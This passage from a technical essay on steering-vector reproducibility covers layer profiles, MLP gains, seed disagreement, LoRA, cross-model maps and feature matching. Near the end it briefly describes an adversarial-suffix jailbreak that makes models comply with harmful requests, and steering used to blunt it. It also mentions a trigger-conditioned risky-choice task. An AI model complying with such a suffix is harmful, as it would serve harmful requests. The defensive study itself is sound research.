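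*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) also provides evidence against a drop in reproducibility at late layers. It compared several vectors for the same concept at each layer and found that their cosines generally rose with depth. If the vectors share training examples, the cosines may be too high, but that wouldn't obviously make them rise with depth. This trend is closer to the refusal profile, which stayed high through layer 24 of 28, than to a profile that peaks in the middle layers.

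*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between vectors from adjacent layers in the last quarter of Gemma-2-9B and the last fifth of Llama, but these compare layers within one run, so they don't measure agreement between runs. The paper also finds that the word "Imagine" accounts for 10% of its analogy vector in Gemma and 8% in Llama. If almost every analogy in the examples leads the model toward "Imagine", a late direction could be highly reproducible partly because it represents that word, much as an early direction can reflect specific words.

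### Pushing on the MLPs

So far, the explanation has been that context makes the signal larger. The middle layers might also remove noise. Scherbakov and colleagues provide relevant evidence from a perturbation test, which measures how an MLP responds to a small push in a chosen direction:

1. Record the vector z that enters the MLP at each token of 32 held-out stories.
2. Choose a direction d of length 1.
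3. Add a push along d that is one tenth as long as a typical z.
4. Run the MLP with and without the push, and subtract the two outputs.
5. Measure how much of this difference lies along d, divide by the length of the push, and average over tokens.

The result is the gain:

G(d) = average of [MLP(z + p·d) − MLP(z)] · d / p

where p is the length of the push. If a push of length 5 changes the MLP's output by −0.95 along d, the gain is −0.19. The block adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, so 1 − 0.19 = 81% of the push remains along d, assuming that the push and the output are on the same scale.

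The researchers tested about 1,000 directions per block. At block 10, the median gain was −0.19 for concept vectors and −0.34 for random directions, so 81% of a push remains along a concept vector and 66% along a random direction. If the mean difference behaved like concept vectors and all the noise like random directions, κ would be multiplied by (0.66/0.81)² = 0.66. The last column applies this calculation, which is not in the paper, to other blocks.

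| Block | Median gain, concept vectors | Median gain, random directions | κ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.34 | 0.66 |
| 14 | −0.12 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| 22 | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 26 | +0.01 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| 30 | +0.02 | −0.00 | 0.96 |

At face value, this would raise signal relative to noise, most strongly in the blocks leading up to the middle. It would also explain why agreement between runs rises and then stays high, since the later MLPs add little to the improvement but don't reverse it.

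But the effect is implausibly large. If the MLPs between these blocks had intermediate effects, κ would fall more than a hundredfold from block 6 to block 22. In Varshney's smaller model, κ for refusal fell by a factor of about 3.5 at most. Attention and the MLPs also add new signal and new noise at every block, so the effects on existing activations shouldn't simply multiply. The noise may also not behave like random directions.

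### Where the noise lies

The gain depends strongly on how much activations vary along a direction. Across blocks 6 to 30, the rank correlation between gain and variance was 0.79 to 0.88, except at block 18, where it was 0.59. In the middle blocks, the gain of a concept vector differed by at most 0.004 from the gain of a principal axis with similar variance. The MLPs therefore shrink concept vectors less because activations vary more along them, and they shrink many directions unrelated to the concept just as little.

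This weakens the case that the MLPs remove noise. Noise is by definition largest along the directions in which examples differ most, while a random direction lies mostly along axes where activations vary little. If the noise in contrast pairs lies along the dominant axes, the MLPs would shrink it even less than they shrink the concept. The next table shows how much this matters for one MLP at block 10, starting from κ = 10.

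| If the noise behaves like | Gain at block 10 | κ after the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | −0.34 | 6.6 |
| The situation shared by both sides of a contrast | −0.16 to −0.19 | 10.0 to 10.8 |
| The dominant axes of the activations | −0.08 | 12.9 |

The gains come from Scherbakov and colleagues, and κ is calculated from them as before. The researchers computed the shared-situation directions by averaging the two sides of a contrast and subtracting the mean of all stories. These directions therefore represent what the stories are about, regardless of side. They are probably a better stand-in for story noise than random directions are, and the MLP's effect on them is almost identical to its effect on the concept.

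Even the study's dominant axes could overlap a lot or very little with the directions along which pair differences vary most. The study measured variance between individual tokens, but κ depends on how much the difference computed from a whole pair varies from one pair to the next. For example, activations may vary a lot from token to token along a direction that separates punctuation from nouns, but that variation may almost disappear when averaged over a story.

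The gain also leaves out any part of the MLP's response at right angles to the push. Suppose a push of (1, 0) produces the response (−0.34, 0.5). The gain is −0.34, but adding the response to the push gives (0.66, 0.5), a vector of length 0.83. The noise has mostly changed direction instead of shrinking. The same can happen to the signal, so κ could rise or fall.

Scherbakov and colleagues did not compare run-to-run agreement before and after these MLPs, so the perturbation results show only that noise removal is possible. Attention may be a better place to look. At block 19, its output was 0.176 in normalised units along the concept contrast and 0.105 along the shared situation. This difference would favour the concept over story content, but it is modest and comes from one block.

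### Selection as a rival explanation

Middle layers could also look stable because researchers choose to study those layers, with contrasts and token positions that work there. Contrasts such as honesty versus deception need context, which puts early layers at a disadvantage. A search for a formal vocabulary direction might give its best results in much earlier layers. Concepts that produce no useful steering vector are probably also less likely to appear in a paper.

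Researchers often choose the layers in advance, as Scherbakov and colleagues did when they measured convergence. Their steering tests also covered only the middle third of the layers.

Changing the token position moved the selected layer even further in the 12B version of Gemma 4 than in E2B. For English, Said and colleagues' procedure selected layer 34 with the last token and layer 3 with the average over tokens. But the choice of layer 3 depended on how the topics were divided. Over twenty divisions, the procedure selected nine different layers for the averaged activations. The agreement of 0.473 at layer 3 was the lowest of the twenty results, and the median was 0.717.

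The Hausa vectors in AfroLlama are an even more extreme case. Raising the permitted overlap with text length from 0.15 to 0.20 moved the selected layer from 0 to 31, almost the full depth of the model, but changed agreement only from 0.430 to 0.482. The best layer can therefore depend on a minor analysis choice when layers at opposite ends of the model agree about equally well.

The choice of contrast could explain Varshney's step between layers 12 and 16, but the choice of layers can't, because the six layers were evenly spaced and measured with the same prompts. Selection and processing may both contribute, and too few profiles have been published to tell how much each does.

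### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would estimate S and N at every layter for the same concepts under two conditions, one where the two sides use matched vocabulary and one where they use different words. Truth and lying can be matched exactly:

- Truth: "The door was locked and the window was open. Mara said the door was locked."
- Lie: "The door was open and the window was locked. Mara said the door was locked."

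The two texts contain the same words the same number of times, so their average embeddings are identical and both S and N are zero. Any difference at a later layer comes from how the model combines the words. Half the pairs should have Mara talk about the window instead, because otherwise "locked" would always come first in the true version and word order would reveal which version is true. In the condition with different words, "said" becomes "admitted" in the true version and "pretended" in the false one.

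The researcher would fix the concepts, the token positions and the number of pairs before looking at any results, and keep concepts that turn out to steer badly. With 800 pairs per condition, divided into four sets with no topic in common, each set gives one vector v per layer. The estimates are then

S = average of vᵢ · vⱼ over the six pairs of sets

N = variance of single-pair differences, summed over coordinates

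It is important to estimate S from the dot product between vectors from different sets, because the squared length of a single vector includes leftover noise. If S = 0.05 and N = 20, a vector from 200 pairs has an average squared length of 0.05 + 20/200 = 0.15. Using that in place of S would give κ = 133 instead of 400. If the estimated S is close to zero or negative, κ is too large to measure.

The explanations predict different results:

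| Explanation | Matched vocabulary | Different vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Context builds the signal | κ starts very high and falls as S grows | κ is already low in early layers and changes less |
| MLPs remove noise | κ falls across the middle MLPs | κ falls across the same MLPs |
| Selection | No consistent advantage for the middle third | No consistent advantage for the middle third |

A researcher can test noise removal directly by recording activations just before and after each MLP and computing κ at both points. This method uses the actual differences between examples, so it requires no assumption about the noise's directions. Doing the same for attention would show which part of the block improves agreement.

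Repeating every run with both the last token and the average over tokens would test whether the change in reproducibility with depth comes from the model or from how the researcher reads its activations. Shortening the texts would test the prediction that the middle layers' advantage grows when there are fewer tokens to average.

Comparing the vectors from the two vocabulary conditions at each layer would show where a direction stops encoding only word choice. The two vectors should be computed from different topics, and their cosine should be corrected for the noise in each. If the early-layer vector from the different-words condition mostly encodes "admitted" and "pretended", its corrected cosine with the matched-vocabulary vector should start low and rise in later layers as both come to represent truth and lying. In the earliest layers, the matched-vocabulary vector may be too noisy for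 the correction to work.

Scherbakov and colleagues processed about two million stories with Qwen3-8B in 5.6 hours on one H200 GPU while recording every layer, so a few thousand short texts would take minutes. Their stories are public and differ widely in how much vocabulary the two sides share, so a rougher version of the experiment could start with them.

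## Training the vector or the model again

The runs so far produced different vectors because they used different texts, and using more texts made the vectors more similar. Training the vector or the model again adds variation that more texts may not remove.

### Many vectors with the same loss

Suppose an optimised vector has two coordinates, (x, y), and the loss is (x − 1)². Training moves x towards 1, but y doesn't affect the loss. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) both have a loss of zero, yet their cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. More data of the same kind wouldn't make the vectors more similar, because the loss on each example would still not depend on y.

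In a real model, few directions are likely to be completely irrelevant, but many may matter very little, and gradient descent moves slowly along those. If the loss has curvature h along some axis, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. After t steps,

distance left = (1 − ηh)ᵗ · starting distance

With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, almost none of the vector's random starting value remains in directions where h = 1, but about 90% remains where h = 0.001. The trained vector therefore keeps most of its starting value in the directions that hardly affect the loss.

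Suppose two runs start from random vectors of length 1, most of which survives, and training adds the same useful part, of length L, to both. Their expected agreement is

c ≈ L² / (L² + 1)

This gives 0.2 for L = 0.5, 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.9 for L = 3. The formula resembles the noise model but doesn't include the number of examples. Starting the vector at zero would remove this source of disagreement. Averaging the vectors from several seeds would reduce it, as would weight decay, which steadily shrinks the components that the loss doesn't constrain.

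Runs with different seeds can also reach different solutions. Suppose the model behaves as desired if either x or y exceeds 1.5, perhaps because two mechanisms can produce the behaviour. One run may end at (2, 0) and another at (0, 2), which are at right angles. Starting every run from zero might not prevent this, since the order of the data could still determine which solution a run reaches.

Testing the midpoint of the two vectors is a quick way to tell the two cases apart. The midpoint of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which still has a loss of zero, whereas the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which doesn't produce the behaviour. If the midpoint of two trained vectors works as well as either vector, the two probably differ mainly in ways the objective ignores.

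### Five runs for one function

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report of disagreement between seeds. It studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model uses information that its training data only implied. The researchers gave Python functions random six-letter codenames, trained Gemma 3 12B to predict the functions' outputs, and tested whether the model could then describe each function in words or code. They also trained a single vector, added only at the codename's tokens, instead of changing the weights. For the function 3x + 2, this worked in early layers.

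For one function, five vectors trained with different seeds had "appreciably low" cosine similarity with each other. This disagreement probably isn't the kind of sampling noise that affects a difference in means, because the runs used different seeds but had to learn the same function.

The random starting vectors may explain part of the disagreement between runs. Wang and colleagues started each vector in a random direction with length 1 and used no weight decay, so nothing removed the components of the starting vector that didn't affect the loss. If the trained vectors ended up much longer than 1, those components can't explain much of the disagreement. Repeating the five runs with every vector initialized to zero would show how much the random starts contributed.

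The cosine also depends on where they added the vector, which was at the output of a block's MLP, before a normalisation step whose result joins the residual stream. Such a step can multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. For example, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but factors of 1 and 0.1 turn them into (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), which have a cosine of 0.83. Vectors from different seeds could therefore agree more or less closely in the residual stream than at the MLP output.

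Another comparison in the study gives stronger evidence that different directions can have the same effect. The researchers averaged activations over many uses of a function's real name, such as "divide_by_four", and subtracted the activation on the codename. Adding this "naive" vector also gave good test results in early layers, but its cosine with the trained vector was very low. The trained vector for a function was no closer to that function's naive vector than to those of other functions.

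The more behaviour the training objective covers, the fewer vectors can satisfy it. In another task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger was present. With the trained vectors, it almost always chose correctly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when the researchers asked whether it had such a trigger. Vectors with equally good validation scores may therefore differ on questions absent from the training data. Adding those questions would rule out some of these vectors and might increase agreement between seeds.

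### The vector inside a low-rank update

Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Wang and colleagues fitted such a correction to a single layer and measured what it added to the layer's output at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between pairs of these 40 additions were almost always close to 1 in absolute value, so the correction mostly added a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever the text.

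Earlier experiments with the same model compared a vector of this kind with one trained directly, both from layer 22, on the task of choosing safe options over risky ones. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, although the directly trained vector had higher validation accuracy than the LoRA correction.

The cosine of 0.5 compares two training methods, so it doesn't measure agreement between runs of the same method. Interpreting it also requires knowing how well each method agrees with itself across seeds. If both methods find the same underlying direction and add unrelated components, their expected cosine is again √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are now each method's agreement between seeds. With c₁ = 1 for LoRA and c₂ = 0.25 for direct training, the expected cosine would be 0.5 even if the useful direction were identical. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.95, the expected cosine would be 0.95, so a cosine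 of 0.5 would mean that the methods find different directions.

Wang and colleagues found that the model's output directions closest to the LoRA vectors for safe behaviour included those for words such as "cautious" and "lowering". For directly trained vectors, fewer of the closest words were relevant, but many still were. This is consistent with a shared direction plus an irrelevant part that differs between runs, but it is weak evidence, and other explanations would fit too.

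### Orthogonal vectors and reinforcement learning

If many unrelated vectors could produce the same behaviour, training should find another good one even when it has to avoid the first. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this with vectors for mathematical reasoning. Each vector started at zero and was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, while the model's own weights stayed frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at layer 14 raised the mean score on six benchmarks from 14.3 to 40.0, and one at layer 15 raised it to 39.2. Fine-tuning all the weights gave a score of 43.8.

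The researchers then trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, requiring each to be orthogonal to the original and to all the earlier new ones. None performed as well as the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. The researchers contrast this with a 2024 report in which Jacob and Turner described more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a model write code. How interchangeable the vectors are may therefore depend on the behaviour.

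This result is compatible with the disagreement between seeds in the function task. For example, if a vector (x, y) has the loss (x − 1)², a run that starts at zero ends at (1, 0), because the gradient never changes y. Every vector orthogonal to (1, 0) has the form (0, y) and fails with a loss of 1. But (1, 3) has a loss of zero, and its cosine with (1, 0) is only 0.32. The orthogonal test can reveal separate solutions, but it can miss a large family of solutions that share one useful component.

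*Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports standard deviations for its scores over three seeds, such as 0.3 for layer 14. The seeds changed only how the model sampled its answers during evaluation, and every run used the same trained vector. A small standard deviation therefore shows that the vector's score is stable, but not that a second training run would give a similar direction or even a similar score.

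The paper does repeat training with different data for the last layer. The original vectors there mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and vectors trained on another mathematics dataset favoured the same words. This shows that the main effect is reproducible, but two vectors can both favour "To" and still have a modest cosine with each other. In Qwen, the cosine between the original vector and the output direction for "To" was 0.37, so that direction accounts for only about 14% of the vector's squared length.

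Researchers sometimes deal with variation between runs by keeping the best one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained vectors that make a base model perform steps found in reasoning models, such as backtracking. They trained three independent sets of vectors for each model and kept the set that did best on held-out problems. This makes sense if the aim is a good vector, but the benchmark results then describe the best of three runs, and a new run would probably do somewhat worse. Computing cosines between the three sets would take little compute and would show how much the directions vary.

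The method also trains a small network that sets each vector's strength during text generation. If that network can output negative strengths, then v with strength 2 has the same effect as −v with strength −2. Vectors from two equivalent runs could then have a cosine of −1, so their signs would need matching, as with principal components, for example by choosing each vector's sign so that its average strength is positive in every run.

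### What the layer changes for an optimised vector

The layer affects how closely averaged vectors agree between runs by changing the noise ratio κ. For optimised vectors, it also affects how many directions serve the objective about equally well.

At the last layer, no later block processes the vector, so it can only raise or lower the probabilities of output words. If the loss specifies the exact next word, nearly any change to the trained vector would raise the loss. A reward for correct answers is less specific. In Qwen, putting "To" at the start of the answer gave about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. If another opening word worked equally well, training with different seeds could produce vectors that favor different words.

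At earlier layers, vectors that look unrelated may have similar effects later in the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measured the average shift that each layer's vector produced at the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The shifts from layers 0 to 26 had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, while the last layer's shift had cosines of around 0.21 with the others. The same measurement would be useful for comparing vectors trained with two seeds at the same layer. If the vectors disagree but their shifts at the end agree, the later blocks are probably discarding most of the difference.

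Training can also fail at particular layers. In Qwen, vectors scored about 21 at layers 23 and 24, compared with 35.5 at layer 22, and performance recovered at layer 25. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. Two vectors trained at layer 23 might disagree simply because neither run found a good solution, and this would look like a dip in reproducibility. A layer profile should therefore show each run's task score beside the cosines.

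Training vectors at all layers together constrains each one less than training them separately. Suppose the behaviour needs a total push of 1, which layers 10 and 11 can both supply. One run may use 0.9 at layer 10 and 0.1 at layer 11, and another may do the reverse. Other small differences between runs would change the direction of the 0.1 vector much more than that of the 0.9 vector, lowering the cosine between the two runs at layer 10. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained one layer at a time for its main analysis because joint training makes it hard to attribute the gain to any one layer.

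A useful layer profile for optimised vectors would separate the sources of disagreement. At each of several layers, a researcher could train one group of vectors from different starting points with the data in the same order, and a second group from the same starting point with the data in different orders. A third group would use new data for each vector. If only the vectors in the first group disagree with each other, the likely cause is that training hasn't removed the influence of the starting point. If the vectors in the third group disagree much more than those in the second, collecting more data should make the vectors more reproducible.

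### Fine-tuning the same model twice

Two copies of a model fine-tuned with different seeds still share coordinates, but the cosine between their concept vectors reflects both changes in the model and noise from the texts.

Using the same texts for both copies of the model removes one source of variation, but it also gives both vectors some of the same noise. If the texts contain an unusual number of storms, both copies will process those storms in similar ways, and both vectors will be affected. A good design therefore uses two disjoint sets of texts with each copy. This gives four vectors per layer, A1 and A2 from copy A and B1 and B2 from copy B, where the number identifies the set of texts.

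The cosine between A1 and A2, c_A, measures the agreement within copy A, and the cosine between B1 and B2, c_B, does the same for copy B. The cosines of A1 with B2 and of A2 with B1 compare the two copies without shared texts. Dividing their mean by √(c_A · c_B) corrects for the remaining noise. For example, if c_A = 0.90, c_B = 0.88 and the mean across copies is 0.72, the corrected value is 0.72/0.89 = 0.81, so the direction itself has probably changed. If A1 and B1 have a cosine of 0.78, the extra 0.06 comes from their shared texts.

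High agreement between the copies may be weak evidence that the fine-tuning is reproducible, because both may have kept the parent's vector, much as the retrained PaliGemma dictionaries stayed close to their common starting point. For example, if the parent's vector is (10, 0) and the two copies have (10, 1) and (10, −1), the copies' vectors have a cosine of 0.98 even though fine-tuning moved them in opposite directions.

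To see what fine-tuning changed, it is better to subtract the parent's vector from each copy's vector and compare the changes, which here have a cosine of −1. Each copy's vector and the parent vector subtracted from it should come from the same texts, so that most of their shared noise cancels. The two copies should use different texts from each other, because subtracting the same noisy parent vector from both would make the changes look alike. The subtraction requires the raw differences in means, before any rescaling to length 1.

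If fine-tuning changes only layer 22, every earlier layer is identical in both copies. The two copies' layer 15 vectors, extracted with the same texts, will then have a cosine of exactly 1, however different the fine-tuned models are. When fine-tuning changes all the layers, a later layer has more altered blocks before it, so agreement might fall with depth even if each block changes equally. A layer profile across fine-tunes should therefore show which layers were trained.

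### Moving trained vectors between related models

Another way to study related models is to train vectors in one and use them in another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved vectors at all layers between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of the mean benchmark scores. The last column gives the recipient's gain from the donor's vectors as a share of its gain from its own vectors.

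| Recipient | Donor | No vectors | Donor's vectors | Own vectors | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Base | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Instruct | 0.5 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Math | 35.8 | 34.8 | 38.9 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Qwen's prompt format | Base | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.01 |

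Most transfers in the study gave some benefit, and the researchers take this to mean that further training largely preserves the useful directions. That is plausible, but the scores measure how well the vectors work, not whether they point the same way. In the 1.5B models, the base model's vectors gave the instruction-tuned model 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, while transfer from the instruction-tuned model to the base model gave only 38%. The cosine between the two models' vectors is the same in both directions, so it couldn't predict this difference.

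The shares also exaggerate some differences. The −0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct looks like serious harm, but it is a loss of one point, because the model's own vectors only added about three. And the result for Llama depended heavily on the prompt. When both versions used the same format, the base model's vectors gave 74% of the possible gain. When the instruction-tuned model used Qwen's format instead, they gave none, although its weights and the vectors were the same. (The share in the last row comes from the published scores and is not in the paper.)

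These models had different types of further training, so the results don't show how well vectors would transfer between two fine-tunes that differ only in seed. Reporting the cosine between donor and recipient vectors at each layer, alongside the transfer scores, would help show whether the direction was preserved or the donor vector works despite pointing in a different direction.

### Models trained from scratch

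Independently trained models need not share axes, so a rotation like the one in the earlier example can make every cosine between them zero. The table shows three concepts in a model with two dimensions and in the same network rotated by 90 degrees:

| Concept | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cosine between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Kindness | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
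| Formality | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Within each model, however, the cosine is 0.8 between the honesty and kindness vectors, 0.6 between kindness and formality, and 0 between honesty and formality. Rotation doesn't change these cosines, so researchers can compare them across models instead.

Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors for 1,036 concepts across Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Within each model, they computed the cosine between each concept's vector and the other 1,035. For each concept, they then computed the rank correlation between these lists of cosines from different models. The median correlation, averaged over the three pairs of models, was 0.987, and a tenth of concepts fell below 0.967. "Setting boundaries" and "active listening" exceeded 0.994, while "exact closed-form solution" was among the lowest at 0.868.

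Agreement of 0.987 is impressive for three separately developed models, but it is not comparable with a run-to-run cosine of 0.987. Profiles depend heavily on a few broad contrasts. In Qwen, six directions account for 64% of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors, and the other two models have closely matching directions. The strongest direction runs roughly from exploitation and sabotage to trust and collaboration.

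Suppose two thirds of each vector's squared length lies in these shared directions, as it does for the median concept, and the remaining third is unrelated between models. If the remaining parts are nearly perpendicular from one concept to another, they hardly affect the cosines within a model, and the profiles would still match well. But even with the shared directions perfectly aligned, the two models' vectors for honesty would have a cosine of only about 0.67. A high profile correlation therefore shows that the models organise concepts similarly, but the vectors themselves could still differ substantially.

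The vectors for all three models also came from the same stories. If stories about honesty and stories about admitting mistakes both contain many apologies, the two vectors may be close in every model partly because of those apologies. Giving each model a different sample of stories, ideally from a different writer, would make the test stricter. The comparison also covers only the middle third of each model's layers, matched by fractional depth. Agreement was high throughout that range and improved towards later layers for Qwen and Llama, but without results from the other layers we can't tell whether agreement is higher in the middle than at the ends.

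### Fitting a map between two models

Someone with a single steering vector and no set of reference concepts can fit a map between the models' activations instead. If an activation h_A in the first model corresponds to h_B in the second through

h_B ≈ R h_A + b

for some matrix R and fixed offset b, then the offset cancels when the mean for the opposite is subtracted from the mean for the concept. The vectors should therefore satisfy v_B ≈ R v_A. The procedure has four steps:

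1. Run both models on ordinary texts that play no part in extracting the concept vectors.
2. At the chosen layer of each model, find the R and b that best predict the second model's activations from the first's.
3. Extract v_A and v_B from other texts.
4. Compute the cosine between R v_A and v_B.

For the example in the table above, R is a rotation by 90 degrees. It moves the first model's honesty vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the second model's vector, so the cosine rises from 0 to 1.

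R must be fitted and tested on separate data because it is so flexible. With 4,096 dimensions in each model, an unrestricted R has almost 17 million entries. If it were fitted to 1,036 pairs of concept vectors, it could usually map every vector exactly to its partner, even if the concept names in one model had been shuffled first, so a cosine of 1 on those vectors would not be evidence that the models agree. Restricting R to rotations and reflections makes it much less flexible, but this requires models of equal width, and R can still overfit.

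The baseline should compare mismatched concepts, such as one model's mapped honesty vector and the other model's formality vector. This is stricter than comparing with random directions, because a map can send most concept vectors towards the same few dominant axes. The map's accuracy in predicting activations on new texts is also worth checking, because if it is low, a low cosine between R v_A and v_B may only mean that the map is poor.

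A concept may appear at different depths in two models, so one option is to compare layer 16 of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The baseline should then also take the best match over the same layers. For retrained models with the same architecture, comparing each layer with its counterpart is simpler and makes a chance match less likely.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

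The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are in arbitrary order, so feature 3 in one run may correspond to feature 11 in the next. Comparing features by number could therefore make two identical dictionaries look unrelated. Researchers have to match the features first, and how they match them affects the result.

Suppose each of two runs learned three features, with these cosines between them:

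| | Run 2, feature 1 | Run 2, feature 2 | Run 2, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Run 1, feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Run 1, feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

If we match each feature from run 1 to its closest feature in run 2, the cosines are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, but two features share a partner and feature 2 of run 2 has none. One-to-one matching prevents this. Picking the highest cosine first would pair the two features numbered 1 and leave the two numbered 2 to be paired at 0.30, for an average of 0.65. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the set of pairs with the highest total cosine. It pairs features 1, 2 and 3 of run 1 with features 2, 1 and 3 of run 2, for an average of 0.80.

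A common rule counts a pair of features from two runs as matched if their cosine exceeds 0.7. Venhoff and colleagues applied this rule to a small autoencoder with 15 features, trained on activations averaged over sentences at layer 16 of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it five times with different seeds, which gives ten comparisons between runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features matched (93.3%), and the mean cosine was 0.886.

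Paulo and Belrose found a matching rate of about 30% for large autoencoders, compared with 93% for this small one. A dictionary of 15 features probably has to capture the strongest patterns in the activations, while one with thousands can divide up the finer detail in many ways. The small autoencoder was also trained on sentence averages, which contain less token-level noise, and this may also have improved its agreement. The 93% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a steering vector taken from a large dictionary.

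The 0.7 cutoff is a convention. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and either one accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Because a cosine of 0.71 counts as a match and 0.69 doesn't, small changes in many cosines can shift the matching rate a lot. Reporting the distribution of cosines as well avoids this problem and lets readers look up the feature they want to use.

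A large component shared by all the features can also inflate these cosines, as a single large coordinate can for steering vectors. Cosines between different features within one run show whether this is happening. If they are around 0.9, matched features from different runs need much higher cosines than that for the match to be evidence of reproducibility.

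## What agreement between runs says about steering

Agreement between runs shows whether new examples would give the same direction. Steering a model also requires a direction that separates unseen texts, represents the concept it is named after, and changes the model's behaviour as intended. A vector can have some of these four properties without having the others.

### Four properties that come apart

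| Present | Missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | Represents the named concept | A Yoruba "sentiment" vector with an agreement of 0.943 that mostly encoded text length |
| Classifies unseen texts | Reproducible | Vectors from 8 stories per side, which ranked 81 to 93% of pairs correctly but had cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Reproducible, classifies | Changes behaviour as intended | Vectors from 1,000 stories per side, added too strongly |
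| Changes behaviour | Reproducible | Vectors trained with different seeds that work but disagree |
| Changes behaviour | Represents the named concept | Random directions that weaken a jailbreak |

The failure at excessive strength comes from Scherbakov and colleagues' test of 20 concepts in seven languages, which steered Qwen3-8B at layer 18. They scaled the vectors by an average activation length that included the first token, which made each push 10 to 16 times as strong as in their main steering test. At the two higher strengths, 19 of the 20 vectors never produced a response that expressed the concept. The other vector, for using the first person, produced a repeated "I". Some of these vectors steer well at moderate strength, so the directions weren't the problem.

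The jailbreak in the last row appends a string of seemingly meaningless tokens that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. Steering Qwen3-8B against the safety-related shifts that the string caused cut the mean harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Matched random directions cut it to 0.377, presumably because any large change to the activations disrupts the effect of a finely tuned string. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions only cut the score from 0.340 to 0.332, while the concept vectors cut it to 0.201. Any steering test therefore needs random vectors as a control.

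Representation is the hardest of the four properties to establish. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues took the real chats and web pages that scored highest along its vector and had a language model judge whether the highest-scoring words expressed the concept. Between 49 and 54% of these texts passed, and every concept had at least one accepted example in every model. But a passage that expresses warmth often expresses empathy too, and in Qwen the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. In a comparison of vectors from separate halves of the stories, such neighbours were further apart than sampling noise would explain, so they are distinct directions, but this doesn't settle which of the two names fits a given vector better.

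### Similarity among single pairs

Some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looks for the reason in the activations used to compute the vectors, and Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends the analysis. Both use the same 36 multiple-choice datasets and layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat as Braun's convergence test. For each dataset, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs and added it while the model answered 500 other questions.

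They measured the effect on each question through the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities:

effect = (logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer) with steering − the same difference without steering

If a model gives the two answers equal probability, an effect of 2 raises the matching answer from 50% to 88%. A negative effect means the vector made the matching answer less likely on that question.

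Two properties of the training activations predicted the results. The first is the mean cosine between the single-pair differences and the steering vector. The second is how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the vector:

d′ = distance between the two means / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are at 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 1 when both are 2, in which case the two groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

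The first measure and run-to-run agreement both depend on κ, but with enough pairs c is high even when single pairs hardly resemble one another. Numbers in Braun's thesis show this. In the most steerable datasets, a typical single-pair difference is about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable ones it is more than four times as long, because differences that point in many directions mostly cancel in the average. If the lengths within a dataset vary little, as Braun found, κ is about this ratio squared, minus 1.

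| | Most steerable datasets | Least steerable datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a single difference ÷ length of the vector | About 2 | More than 4 |
| Implied κ | 3 | More than 15 |
| Implied mean cosine between single pairs, ρ | 0.25 | Below 0.06 |
| Expected c with 250 pairs per run | 0.99 | Below 0.94 |
| Questions moved the wrong way | 9.5–22.5% | About half |

The three middle rows are calculated here and aren't in the thesis. Even if the length ratio were 5, the expected agreement would be 0.91. A researcher who checked only c would probably accept vectors from both groups, although the vectors in one group steer the model the wrong way on about half of the questions.

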